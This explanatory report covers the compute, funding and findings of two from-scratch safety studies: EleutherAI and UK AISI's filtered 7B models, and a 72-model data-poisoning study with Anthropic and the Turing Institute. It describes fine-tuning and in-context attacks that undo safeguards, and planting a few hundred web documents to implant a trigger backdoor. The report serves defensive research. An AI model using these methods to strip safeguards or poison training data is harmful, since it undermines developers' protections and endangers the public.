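# How partnerships among nonprofits, AI security institutes and AI labs supplied the compute for from-scratch safety research

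## What a safety run from scratch needs, and who can supply it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities depend on its parameters, or weights, which are several billion numbers, and on the text its developers use to set them. In most safety research, researchers test or adjust a finished model. A smaller number of studies examine the effects of the training text itself, which requires training a model from scratch. Few independent groups can pay for that alone. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and releases open language models, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to train models of about 7 billion parameters on filtered data, using a rented cluster. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, worked with the same institute and the Alan Turing Institute to train 72 models for a poisoning study. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, pretrains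 its own open models.

### The stages of training

Training starts from random weights. The developers split a very large corpus into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Pretraining repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens. It accounts for nearly all of a model's factual knowledge and, for research models of the size discussed here, nearly all of the cost.

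Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage called annealing, which some call midtraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as refreshing the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and using a larger share of high-quality and specialised text. The EleutherAI project trained the paper's models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then annealed them on another 50 billion.

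Fine-tuning continues a model's training after pretraining, on a much smaller set of examples, usually to make the model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues used at most 300 million tokens to fine-tune their finished models, less than a thousandth of the number used to train them. This difference largely explains why university groups write far more papers about fine-tuning than about pretraining.

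During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one point in the run. Anyone who has a checkpoint can resume training from it, and can continue the original run faithfully if the developers also saved the optimizer's internal state and published their code and data. EleutherAI did this for Pythia, an older family of open models.

### Why some questions need a fresh run

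To test whether removing documents about dangerous biology leaves a model ignorant of the subject, a researcher needs two models that are alike in everything except those documents. Published models don't allow this comparison because they also differ in size, settings, length of training and thousands of unrecorded choices about data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, EleutherAI explains that it kept parameter counts and settings identical so that any difference in what the models know would be an effect of the filtering. The team also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one full pass through their smaller datasets, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

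The same logic applies to adding documents. To learn how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden behaviour, the experimenter has to know exactly how many were in the training data and how much clean text surrounded them. For a model downloaded from the internet, only the developer knows this, unless it has published the data.

Fine-tuning is cheaper than training from scratch, but it is a poor substitute in studies of removing knowledge from a model. A developer can fine-tune a model to keep quiet about a subject, but the knowledge tends to stay in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a few hundred steps or fewer of further fine-tuning undid such safeguards. Only pretraining can produce a model that never learned the subject. It is less clear whether studies of added documents also require training from scratch. *Persistent Pre-Training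 Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an early study of planted documents, argues that training from scratch may behave quite differently from fine-tuning a finished model, but presents this as a belief rather than a measured result. Researchers can answer some questions about added documents by resuming training from a checkpoint. Souly, Rando and colleagues did this with a Pythia checkpoint for the secondary experiments in their 72-model study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), citing the cost of full runs.

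### The bill

Researchers estimate the computation in a training run with a rule from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work on scaling:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For each token, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOPs. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, the other 4.

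At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would train on 140 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues adopt this ratio from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) as the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹), or about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. If one GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a reasonable assumption for an Nvidia H100 in a well-tuned job, the run takes about 4,100 GPU-hours, or a little under three days on 64 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost around $8,000.

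A decently funded university group could find that sum. Several things then push it up.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule becomes 120 × parameters², so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute. Real runs also use more compute than the rule predicts. O'Brien and colleagues measured a multiplier of 8.32 on their own runs, where the formula has 6, mainly because their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. They also trained on about four times as much text as in the example above, and one of their runs took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP, more than five times the figure in that example.

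Training more than one model multiplies the compute by a larger factor. A filtering study needs at least an unfiltered baseline and one filtered model, and in practice several filtered ones, because nobody knows beforehand how strict the filter should be. Two runs on identical data still end up slightly different because they start from different random weights or process the documents in a different order. A number called the seed sets these random choices, so repeating a run with new seeds shows how much of a difference between two models is due to chance.

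The compute adds up quickly when a study needs many models. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the standard amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of size and data with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, and repeated every set-up with three seeds, for a total of 72 models. Applying the rule to all of them gives about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 43 times the worked example. On the same assumptions as before, that is about 175,000 GPU-hours and $350,000. The nine largest models account for more than 70 per cent of the compute and the 54 smallest for about 7 per cent, so a group with little money can afford many repeated runs at small scale but almost none at the scale where the results are most interesting.

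Researchers respond by designing studies that use less compute. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* looked for the smallest share of planted text that still works, but because of the cost it tested only its most potent attack. Sharing the early part of a run between models also saves compute, and it sacrifices less. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released include four checkpoints from just before annealing and six finished models that differ only in how strictly the team filtered each stage. If the six branch off from the four, as the list implies, training them all took about 2.3 trillion tokens instead of the 3.3 trillion that separate runs would have needed.

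### The other inputs, and who holds them

Besides processors and the money to pay for them, a run needs engineers who have done this before. The processors have to work together as a cluster for days or weeks, and when hardware fails, someone has to notice, restart from the last checkpoint and find the fault. O'Brien and colleagues thank Prime Intellect, a computing company, for its quick support whenever the cluster had hardware trouble during pretraining.

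General web text is free to download in prepared form, but expert-labelled text on a sensitive subject can be expensive. The filtering study relied on WMDP, a public set of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions and papers that its creators reported spending over $200,000 on. That is on the same order as the cost of the whole 72-model sweep at the assumed rent, and the filtering team could use the material only because WMDP's creators share it.

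The project also needs a research question worth the expense, and permission to publish. An employer, a funder or the owner of the machines may have a say in whether the paper, the weights or the data can be released.

A nonprofit such as EleutherAI usually has a research question and the freedom to publish, and it may have a few excellent engineers, but it lacks machines and the money to rent them for long. EleutherAI blames cost and effort for keeping academic and nonprofit researchers out of pretraining. It says companies have the computing power and expertise but prefer not to reveal their methods, for fear of competitors and copyright suits. EleutherAI has an interest in this account, since openness is what it offers. The poisoning study is also a partial counterexample, as three of its authors list Anthropic as an affiliation. But that study used models trained for the purpose and a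 published attack, so it revealed little about how Anthropic builds its products. A company can supply nearly every input on the list, but outsiders can't count on it to study an awkward question and publish the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models before their release, advises governments on the risks and funds research into safeguards. According to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

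The AI Security Institute is rich by the standards of this field. It lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But much of the institute's work starts from models that companies have built and agreed to show it early, so it has less practice in pretraining and some reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Its research questions also follow ministers' priorities. In the statement to the UK Parliament announcing its new name, the minister stressed serious risks with security implications and placed bias and freedom of speech outside the institute's focus.

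The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It was founded in 2015 and added AI to its remit in 2017 (The Alan Turing Institute, 2024). It is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee (The Alan Turing Institute, *Privacy Policy*), so it is not part of the civil service.

The Alan Turing Institute still depends on public money, and its funder has used that to press for changes. In its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, credited the institute with scientific excellence but found its value for money unsatisfactory, and recommended a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. By the end of November 2026, reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress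 on ‘value for money’* (2026). An institute like this brings researchers, university connections and a habit of publishing, but has less experience with large training runs. The Alan Turing Institute's October 2026 job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, seeks someone to lead model development that includes "medium-scale pre-training" and to help secure the funding, data and compute.

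### Four ways to get the machines

A group without a cluster can rent one from a cloud company, paying by the GPU-hour or for a block of weeks. The group decides what to run and owes the supplier only money, so renting best protects its independence, but it is also the hardest arrangement to afford. The group still pays for the hours used by a job that crashes overnight.

A company may instead donate computing time, known as in-kind compute, which recipients cannot use for salaries or data. The donor chooses how much to give and when, often from capacity that customers are not using, so the donation may not accommodate a long run, but it suits small pieces of work. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the processors on which O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters.

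A third route is an allocation on a public supercomputer, a fixed amount of computing time granted after an application or under a standing agreement such as UK AISI's priority access. An allocation is free to researchers, but it takes time to obtain and usually has an end date, and their jobs are queued with those of other users. The filtering team used one such machine, the British cluster Isambard, to attack its finished models.

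Finally, a partner that owns a cluster can do the runs itself. The outside researchers help design the experiment, and the partner's staff launch the jobs and send back checkpoints or measurements. The outsiders then need neither money for compute nor cluster engineers, and this is often the only way they can reach the largest scales. It also leaves them most dependent on the partner, because they see only what it shares, whereas under a rental contract they would hold the logs and weights themselves. If the partner loses interest halfway through a set of seeds, they can't finish it.

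## EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute: filtered 7B models on a rented cluster

EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had described but not released for download. The group had no cluster of its own, so it relied on companies that had one. CoreWeave provided the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI released in 2022. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the GPUs for the Pythia models in 2023.

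These donations gave EleutherAI software and experience as well as models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models with EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX software, split text into tokens the same way as GPT-NeoX-20B, and copied the architecture of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The study's three EleutherAI authors, Kyle O'Brien, Quentin Anthony and Stella Biderman, had all worked on Pythia too. A group without that software and experience would have had to use some of its compute to find settings that work.

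The filtering study appeared in August 2025, and the team revised the paper in February 2026. This time EleutherAI used donated GPUs only to prepare the filters. For the long training runs, the team needed 128 identical processors for days at a stretch, which it got under a paid contract.

| Stage | Machines | Source of the machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the filters | GPUs, number not stated | Donation from CoreWeave | Not stated |
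| Filtering the training data | 80 Nvidia H100s | Not stated | About 1.5 days |
| Pretraining and annealing | 128 Nvidia H100s | Compute contract for $476,000 | About 5 days for a full run |
| Fine-tuning attacks | 2 Nvidia H200s | Isambard, a British public cluster | About 17 hours |

### Building the filters

The team wanted a model that knew little about one part of biology but was otherwise normal. It chose biology because developers often name biological weapons as a risk, and because the WMDP collection already held most of the data the team needed. WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 24,453 scientific papers on the sensitive topics, and 66,360 on biology in general. The questions test proxy knowledge, meaning facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to know to do harm. Using a proxy let the team publish more of its methods and results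 than it could have with dangerous material.

The pretraining data contained about 410 million web documents, and the annealing data another 89 million. Having a large language model read them all would have taken a great deal of compute, so the team built a two-step filter whose first step could clear most of the documents with little compute.

For the first step, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, go through 15,231 of the sensitive papers and list technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then had the model recheck each term individually. To remove terms that were too common in general biology papers, they kept a term only if the sensitive papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences. That left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A simple text search flagged every document that contained two or more of them, or 8.42 per cent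 of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents.

In the team's tests, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the documents that contained proxy knowledge. But it also flagged a lot of harmless text. When the test set included ordinary web pages, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged contained proxy knowledge.

In the second step, a small text classifier, ModernBERT-Large, estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain proxy knowledge. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled ones were scientific papers, but the same facts might appear on the web in a lecture transcript, an exam or a news article. So the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 flagged web pages, and a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers in those other forms.

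They set the classifier to err heavily on the side of removal, rejecting any document with an estimated probability above about 1 per cent. Even so, the second step cut the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. With the threshold at 50 per cent, the two steps together removed only 2.02 per cent of the annealing documents and 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83 per cent of the computation in one training run. About two thirds of that went on generating and labelling examples with the Llama models. Filtering takes up a larger share of the rental bill, because renters pay for time. It ran for a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is about 18 per cent of the GPU-hours in a full training run. The gap is probably due to GPUs standing idle or working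 well below capacity, for instance while CPUs searched for blocklist terms. A better-organised job could close much of the gap, and the filtered data can be used to train several models. Still, a small group planning a similar study should budget more than 1 per cent of the cost of a training run for filtering.

### What $476,000 bought

During pretraining, each H100 sustained 5.58 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 56 per cent of Nvidia's advertised peak. More than a quarter of this was overhead, mainly from recomputation done to save memory. Excluding this overhead, the rate was about 4 × 10¹⁴, the figure assumed in the previous section's worked example. A full run of 3.14 × 10²² FLOP takes 15,632 GPU-hours at the sustained rate, or about five days on the cluster. At a constant speed, the 500-billion-token stage takes roughly 111 hours and annealing takes 11.

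O'Brien and colleagues report that they did all the pretraining runs under a compute contract worth $476,000. They do not itemise it, but the models they released allow a rough check. If the six finished models that O'Brien and colleagues published all continued from the four checkpoints saved before annealing, and the team trained nothing else, the arithmetic is:

(4 × 500 billion) + (6 × 50 billion) = 2,300 billion tokens

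(2,300 ÷ 550) × 15,632 ≈ 65,400 GPU-hours

$476,000 ÷ 65,400 ≈ $7.30 per GPU-hour

The team also released two models from a failed side experiment, described below, that may have needed their own annealing stages. Counting those stages raises the total to about 68,200 GPU-hours and lowers the price per GPU-hour to about $7.00.

Either price is more than three times the $2 per GPU-hour assumed in the previous section. The team may have paid a high rate, but it seems more likely that the contract also covered hours that produced no released model, such as short tests, crashed jobs and abandoned runs. If the contract reserved the cluster for a fixed period, the team would also have paid for days spent fixing faults or deciding what to train next. At $2 per GPU-hour, $476,000 would rent 128 H100s for about 77 days, and the released models account for 21 of those. The contract price is therefore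 a safer starting point for planning a similar study, since the cost of the successful runs alone could be far too low.

Nearly a quarter of the estimated hours went into a model whose scores the team did not report. It was trained with the most selective filter, which removed less than 1 per cent of the pretraining documents. Its scores would have shown whether developers can keep the same knowledge out of a model while discarding a ninth as much text, which matters to any company that might adopt the method. Since the weights are public, another group could evaluate the model without having to train it.

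### Who paid and who did the work

O'Brien and colleagues do not say who paid for the cluster, either in the paper or in EleutherAI's blog post about it. The payer is also not named in the partners' announcements, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* and the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues thank Prime Intellect for fixing hardware problems, which suggests that the company supplied or arranged the cluster. This doesn't show who signed the contract or paid, and no statement by Prime Intellect on the subject was found.

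The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes monthly lists of its payments above £25,000. Partial searches of the lists for January and May 2025 found no payment to EleutherAI or Prime Intellect, though the May list includes about £93,000 to the consultancy Deloitte under the institute's old name. The payer is still unidentified and could be the government, because the searches covered only a small part of the year's payments and public money could have reached the contract through another body.

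Who paid for the runs would affect how readers see the study. The UK AI Security Institute cites the study in a post that counts curating training data among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. If the institute paid, a government body funded the main evidence for its own advice. If EleutherAI paid from its own grants, it could have trained the models without the institute, and the partnership mattered mostly for staffing and testing.

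O'Brien and colleagues credit Biderman, of EleutherAI, with the original idea. O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining. Stephen Casper, of the AI Security Institute, led the attacks on the finished models and the work on the alternative safeguards the team used for comparison. Five of the other authors gave technical, logistical and writing support, and Biderman, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal advised.

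Three of the ten authors list EleutherAI as their affiliation and seven list the institute. Two of the seven, Gal and Xander Davies, also list Oxford. The $476,000 did not cover any of the authors' time. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship partly supported O'Brien, and Jai Patel, who is not one of the ten, coordinated logistics between EleutherAI and the institute. EleutherAI's researchers had the idea and trained the models, but the University of Oxford's announcement quotes Gal and Casper and nobody from EleutherAI.

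In effect, EleutherAI built the defence and the institute attacked it. That gave the study a partial check, because the person leading the attacks had not led the filtering. But the test was not independent, since the attackers were co-authors and both organisations had reasons to hope that filtering would work. EleutherAI wants open models to remain acceptable to governments, and the institute was looking for safeguards that people who download a model can't easily remove.

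### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's original questions were a poor measure of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among the four options. Three larger language models each got more than half of the questions right when the team showed them only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the 405 questions that all three models could guess, which left 868.

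The researchers also ran a test on 1,076 questions without showing the model the four options together. For each option, they calculated the probability the model assigned to that text as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as the model's answer. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by comparing the options and eliminating the odd ones. The table gives the scores of the unfiltered baseline and four of the filtered models. "General knowledge" is the average of four standard tests unrelated to the filter.

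| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice (%) | Options hidden (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Blocklist | Both steps | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.25 | 25.74 | 57.37 |
| Both steps | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 56.22 |

When the answer options are hidden, all four filtered models score within two points of 25 per cent, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' description of their best filters as bringing the models close to random chance. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the best filtered model still scores 34 per cent, so filtering removed only about half of the baseline's advantage over random guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at guessing from the options, which the team's clean-up would not have removed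 completely.

The team also tested whether the filtered models scored lower because they had seen fewer exam-style documents during training. It fine-tuned the baseline and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both improved by about two points on the biology questions, and the filtered model remained nearly ten points behind. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains little of the gap.

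Filtering did no visible harm to general knowledge, and the average score rose for three of the four filtered models. The rise is weak evidence of a benefit, because nearly all of the gain in the model with the highest average comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and LAMBADA scores also jumped by 8 to 10 points in the small fine-tuning check. The released collection does not repeat any combination of filters with another seed, so a difference of a point or two between two filtered models could easily be chance. Chance is a much harder explanation to support for the difference of about ten points between the baseline and all four filtered models on the hidden-options test.

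These results alone wouldn't justify the cost of pretraining, because the team found that circuit breaking, a safeguard developers can add to a finished model without training a new one from scratch, worked about as well under ordinary questioning. Circuit breaking trains small extra components that scramble the model's internal processing when the input concerns a forbidden subject and leave it alone otherwise. It did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. The case for filtering therefore depends on how well it withstands tampering with the model.

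### Attacks on the finished models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue to train it. The team simulated an attacker doing this by fine-tuning its models on the sensitive WMDP papers, the collection the test questions came from. Each attack used 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates to the weights. The researchers attacked each model four times, twice by training all of its weights and twice by training only a small set of added weights.

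O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered baseline after the attack. The filtered models met this standard. They learned some of the material, but still scored clearly below the baseline after 10,000 steps. The model with circuit breaking returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of biology papers also undid circuit breaking, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents could therefore remove this safeguard without meaning to.

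O'Brien and colleagues also tried altering the models' internal signals without changing any weights. These attacks worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice test but failed when the options were hidden. They suspect that the attack taught the models a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

The UK AI Security Institute describes filtering as "over 10x more effective" at resisting fine-tuning attacks than defences added after training, and the University of Oxford makes a similar claim. The figure measures how much fine-tuning the safeguard withstands, not how dangerous the model is or how much money an attacker needs. Earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps, so 10,000 steps is a large improvement from a very low starting point.

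The attack used two H200s for 17 hours, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $100 at the rent assumed earlier. Training one of the models took about 460 times as many GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more. They hope the scarcity of good training material will limit attackers, and cite the large sum that WMDP's creators spent on the whole collection.

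That argument has some merit, because an attacker needs to know which documents are useful. But the papers in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Much of the effort goes into choosing and labelling documents, and a capable language model may be able to do some of this, as Llama did for the filter. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

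These attacks ran on Isambard. GW4, an alliance of four British universities, maintains it with the Met Office, the national weather service. The UK government has promised the AI Security Institute dedicated access to public computing, but O'Brien and colleagues do not explain how they obtained their time on Isambard. The arrangement suited the work because an attack on one model is a short job on two processors, so it can wait in a queue or restart after a failure in a way that a five-day run on 128 processors can't.

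### Information in the prompt

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of sensitive papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the baseline with it.

Circuit breaking was better at blocking this because it disrupts the model's handling of the whole subject, wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. But every defence, including the combination, failed when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract. This attack is realistic for an open-weight model, because the same person can fine-tune the model and supply the abstract.

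O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can find the right document with a search tool, the model adds little, since the attacker could just read the document. This is reasonable for a model that only answers questions about a passage, but less convincing for a system that can search for documents, combine them and use them to carry out long tasks. Such a system's work may help the attacker more than any single fact it has memorised. The study's 6.9-billion-parameter models were far too weak to test this.

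A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the same weakness by training a model without the sensitive knowledge and connecting it to a library of biology papers only when a trusted researcher is using it. The company would then control access to the library, which is easier to monitor than knowledge spread through billions of weights.

In addition to filtering, the team tried teaching its models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the sensitive papers with errors and mixed the results into the annealing data. One version contained subtle mistakes that a layperson would miss, and the other was close to nonsense. Neither protected the models better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even wrong text made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them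 guess.

Earlier studies had found that removing harmful text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues also tested this for toxic language and obedience to harmful requests, using two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had already trained, one with filtering and one without. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour worked much better on it than on the unfiltered model. The researchers think filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. This explanation fits both sets of results, but one comparison between two small models isn't enough to confirm it.

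### Limits that came from the budget

O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens, citing "logistical and financial considerations". By then the baseline had passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology questions, and they spent the rest of their compute on filtered versions. They had given the annealing data an unusually large share of scientific text so that the baseline would learn enough biology for the effect of filtering to show.

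The 50 per cent threshold was a low bar, given that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the same questions. On the 868 questions left after the clean-up, the baseline scored 43 per cent. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 58 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65 per cent. The study therefore shows that filtering can keep a model with fairly little knowledge from learning one more subject. Filtering may work less well on a model trained on ten times as much text, because the same filter lets through a larger number of relevant documents when the corpus is larger, and a more capable model may be able to work out missing facts from the biology it is allowed to learn.

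Compute requirements also affected which methods the team used for comparison. The team left out TAR, a method designed specifically to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, partly because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate to run. Earlier studies had found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged models' other abilities, so including it might not have changed the ranking. But without TAR, the claim of a tenfold improvement rests mainly on a comparison with circuit breaking and its variants.

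Other gaps seem to result from the budget, although O'Brien and colleagues do not attribute them to it. They trained models of only one size, so nobody can tell from their results whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. They barely tuned the training settings. They also did not repeat any combination of filters with a new seed. Each full rerun would have taken about 15,600 GPU-hours. Repeating only the annealing stage would have taken about 1,400, but it would have measured only the variation from that stage.

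The money paid for a test at a larger scale than comparable work had reached. The other open studies of safety filtering at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The most similar study, which also tried to remove specific abilities, used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model about 14 times as large and attacked it for 20 times as many steps. They leave to future work larger and more capable filtered models, and measurements of how the effect changes with size. If the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed, compute grows with the square of model size, so repeating their design with 70 billion parameters would take about 100 times as much compute. At the contract's apparent price, that would cost nearly $50 million.

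## Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute: 72 models for a poisoning study

Developers collect much of the pretraining data for language models from the public web, so anyone who wants to change a future model's behaviour can publish documents and hope that a developer picks them up. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The planted documents may give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular piece of text, called the trigger. Ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

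In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much planted text an attacker needs to poison a model, and whether that amount grows with the model's size.

### A share of the data or a number of documents

Researchers had usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so if attackers need a fixed percentage, they must plant more documents to poison a larger model, and the largest models are the safest. The planted documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 0.1 per cent comes to about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, and about 155,000 for a model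 with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens.

The other possibility is that a model learns the backdoor after training on a certain number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much other data it trains on. In that case, a larger corpus helps the attacker, because it offers more places to plant the same few documents.

A successful attack on one model can't show whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. If 250 documents corrupt a model trained on 12 billion tokens, where they make up 0.0035 per cent of the data, either figure could explain the result. Telling them apart requires keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean text. Model size complicates this test because developers increase size and data together. More clean text might dilute the poisoned documents, while more parameters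 might help the model learn from fewer examples, an effect for which Souly and colleagues cite earlier evidence. The two effects could cancel out at one model size but not at another.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* could not show this because its models of different sizes were all trained on the same amount of text. To test normal practice, a study needs models of several sizes, each trained on text in proportion to its size. To separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the number of parameters, it also needs models of one size trained on different amounts of text.

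### The sweep and its computation

Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They placed the 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in the data. The researchers don't report measurements of the computation they used, but the FLOP rule gives an estimate of how the computation was divided among the model sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Models | FLOP for all of them | Share of total |
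|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion | 27 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion | 27 | 1.5 × 10²² | 6% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 9 | 5.3 × 10²² | 21% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 9 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 72% |
| Total | | 72 | 2.5 × 10²³ | |

Training one model with 13 billion parameters takes 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹), or about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than all 54 models of the two smaller sizes combined. This probably explains why only those two sizes were also trained on half and double the amount of text. Doing the same at 13 billion parameters would have taken another 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the whole sweep. One model with 70 billion parameters, at the same ratio of text to parameters, would have taken 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

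The earlier estimate of $350,000 for the sweep assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The filtering project's contract implies a higher figure. By the same rule, that project's released models took about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, under a contract worth $476,000. The sweep used about 2.6 times as much compute, so at that price it would have cost about $1.3 million. A company that already has many chips might pay closer to the lower figure, although it couldn't use those chips for anything else during the research.

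Souly and colleagues avoided needing even more compute by using a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears. Anthropic says in its post on the study that they chose it because success is easy to measure, and researchers can measure it on a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is much harder to study this way, because a model that has only been pretrained has not learned to refuse and will continue harmful text with or without a trigger. The researchers would have had to finish every run and put every model through safety training before they could see whether the attack had worked. With the gibberish backdoor, they could test checkpoints throughout each run and watch it appear.

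Souly and colleagues also needed to train fewer models because they used each one as its own control, comparing its output with and without the trigger. Because the sweep contains no unpoisoned models, it can't show whether the planted documents slightly reduced the models' general abilities. They checked that separately on a poisoned version of the open Pythia model and found no significant loss.

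### Who ran what, and on whose machines

Thirteen people wrote the paper. Six list the Alan Turing Institute as their affiliation, four the AI Security Institute and three Anthropic. Their statement of contributions shows where each part of the work took place.

| Part of the study | People | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that led to the hypothesis | Ed Chapman and Xander Davies | Alan Turing Institute; AI Security Institute |
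| The 72-model sweep | Javier Rando, advised by Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones | Anthropic |
| Most of the checkpoint and fine-tuning experiments | Alexandra Souly | AI Security Institute |
| Various experiments in the appendices | Burak Hasircioglu, Ezzeldin Shereen, Carlos Mougan and Vasilios Mavroudis | Alan Turing Institute |
| Leading the writing | Robert Kirk | AI Security Institute |

Davies and Kirk led the project, and both correspondence addresses are at the government department that houses the AI Security Institute. The idea that the number of documents matters therefore came from experiments by two researchers at publicly funded bodies, and a researcher at a company then ran the most expensive test of it. Without Anthropic, the institutes would have had to find compute elsewhere to get 72 models whose whole training history they knew. They would still have had their hypothesis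 and some evidence for it from fine-tuning and from Pythia checkpoints.

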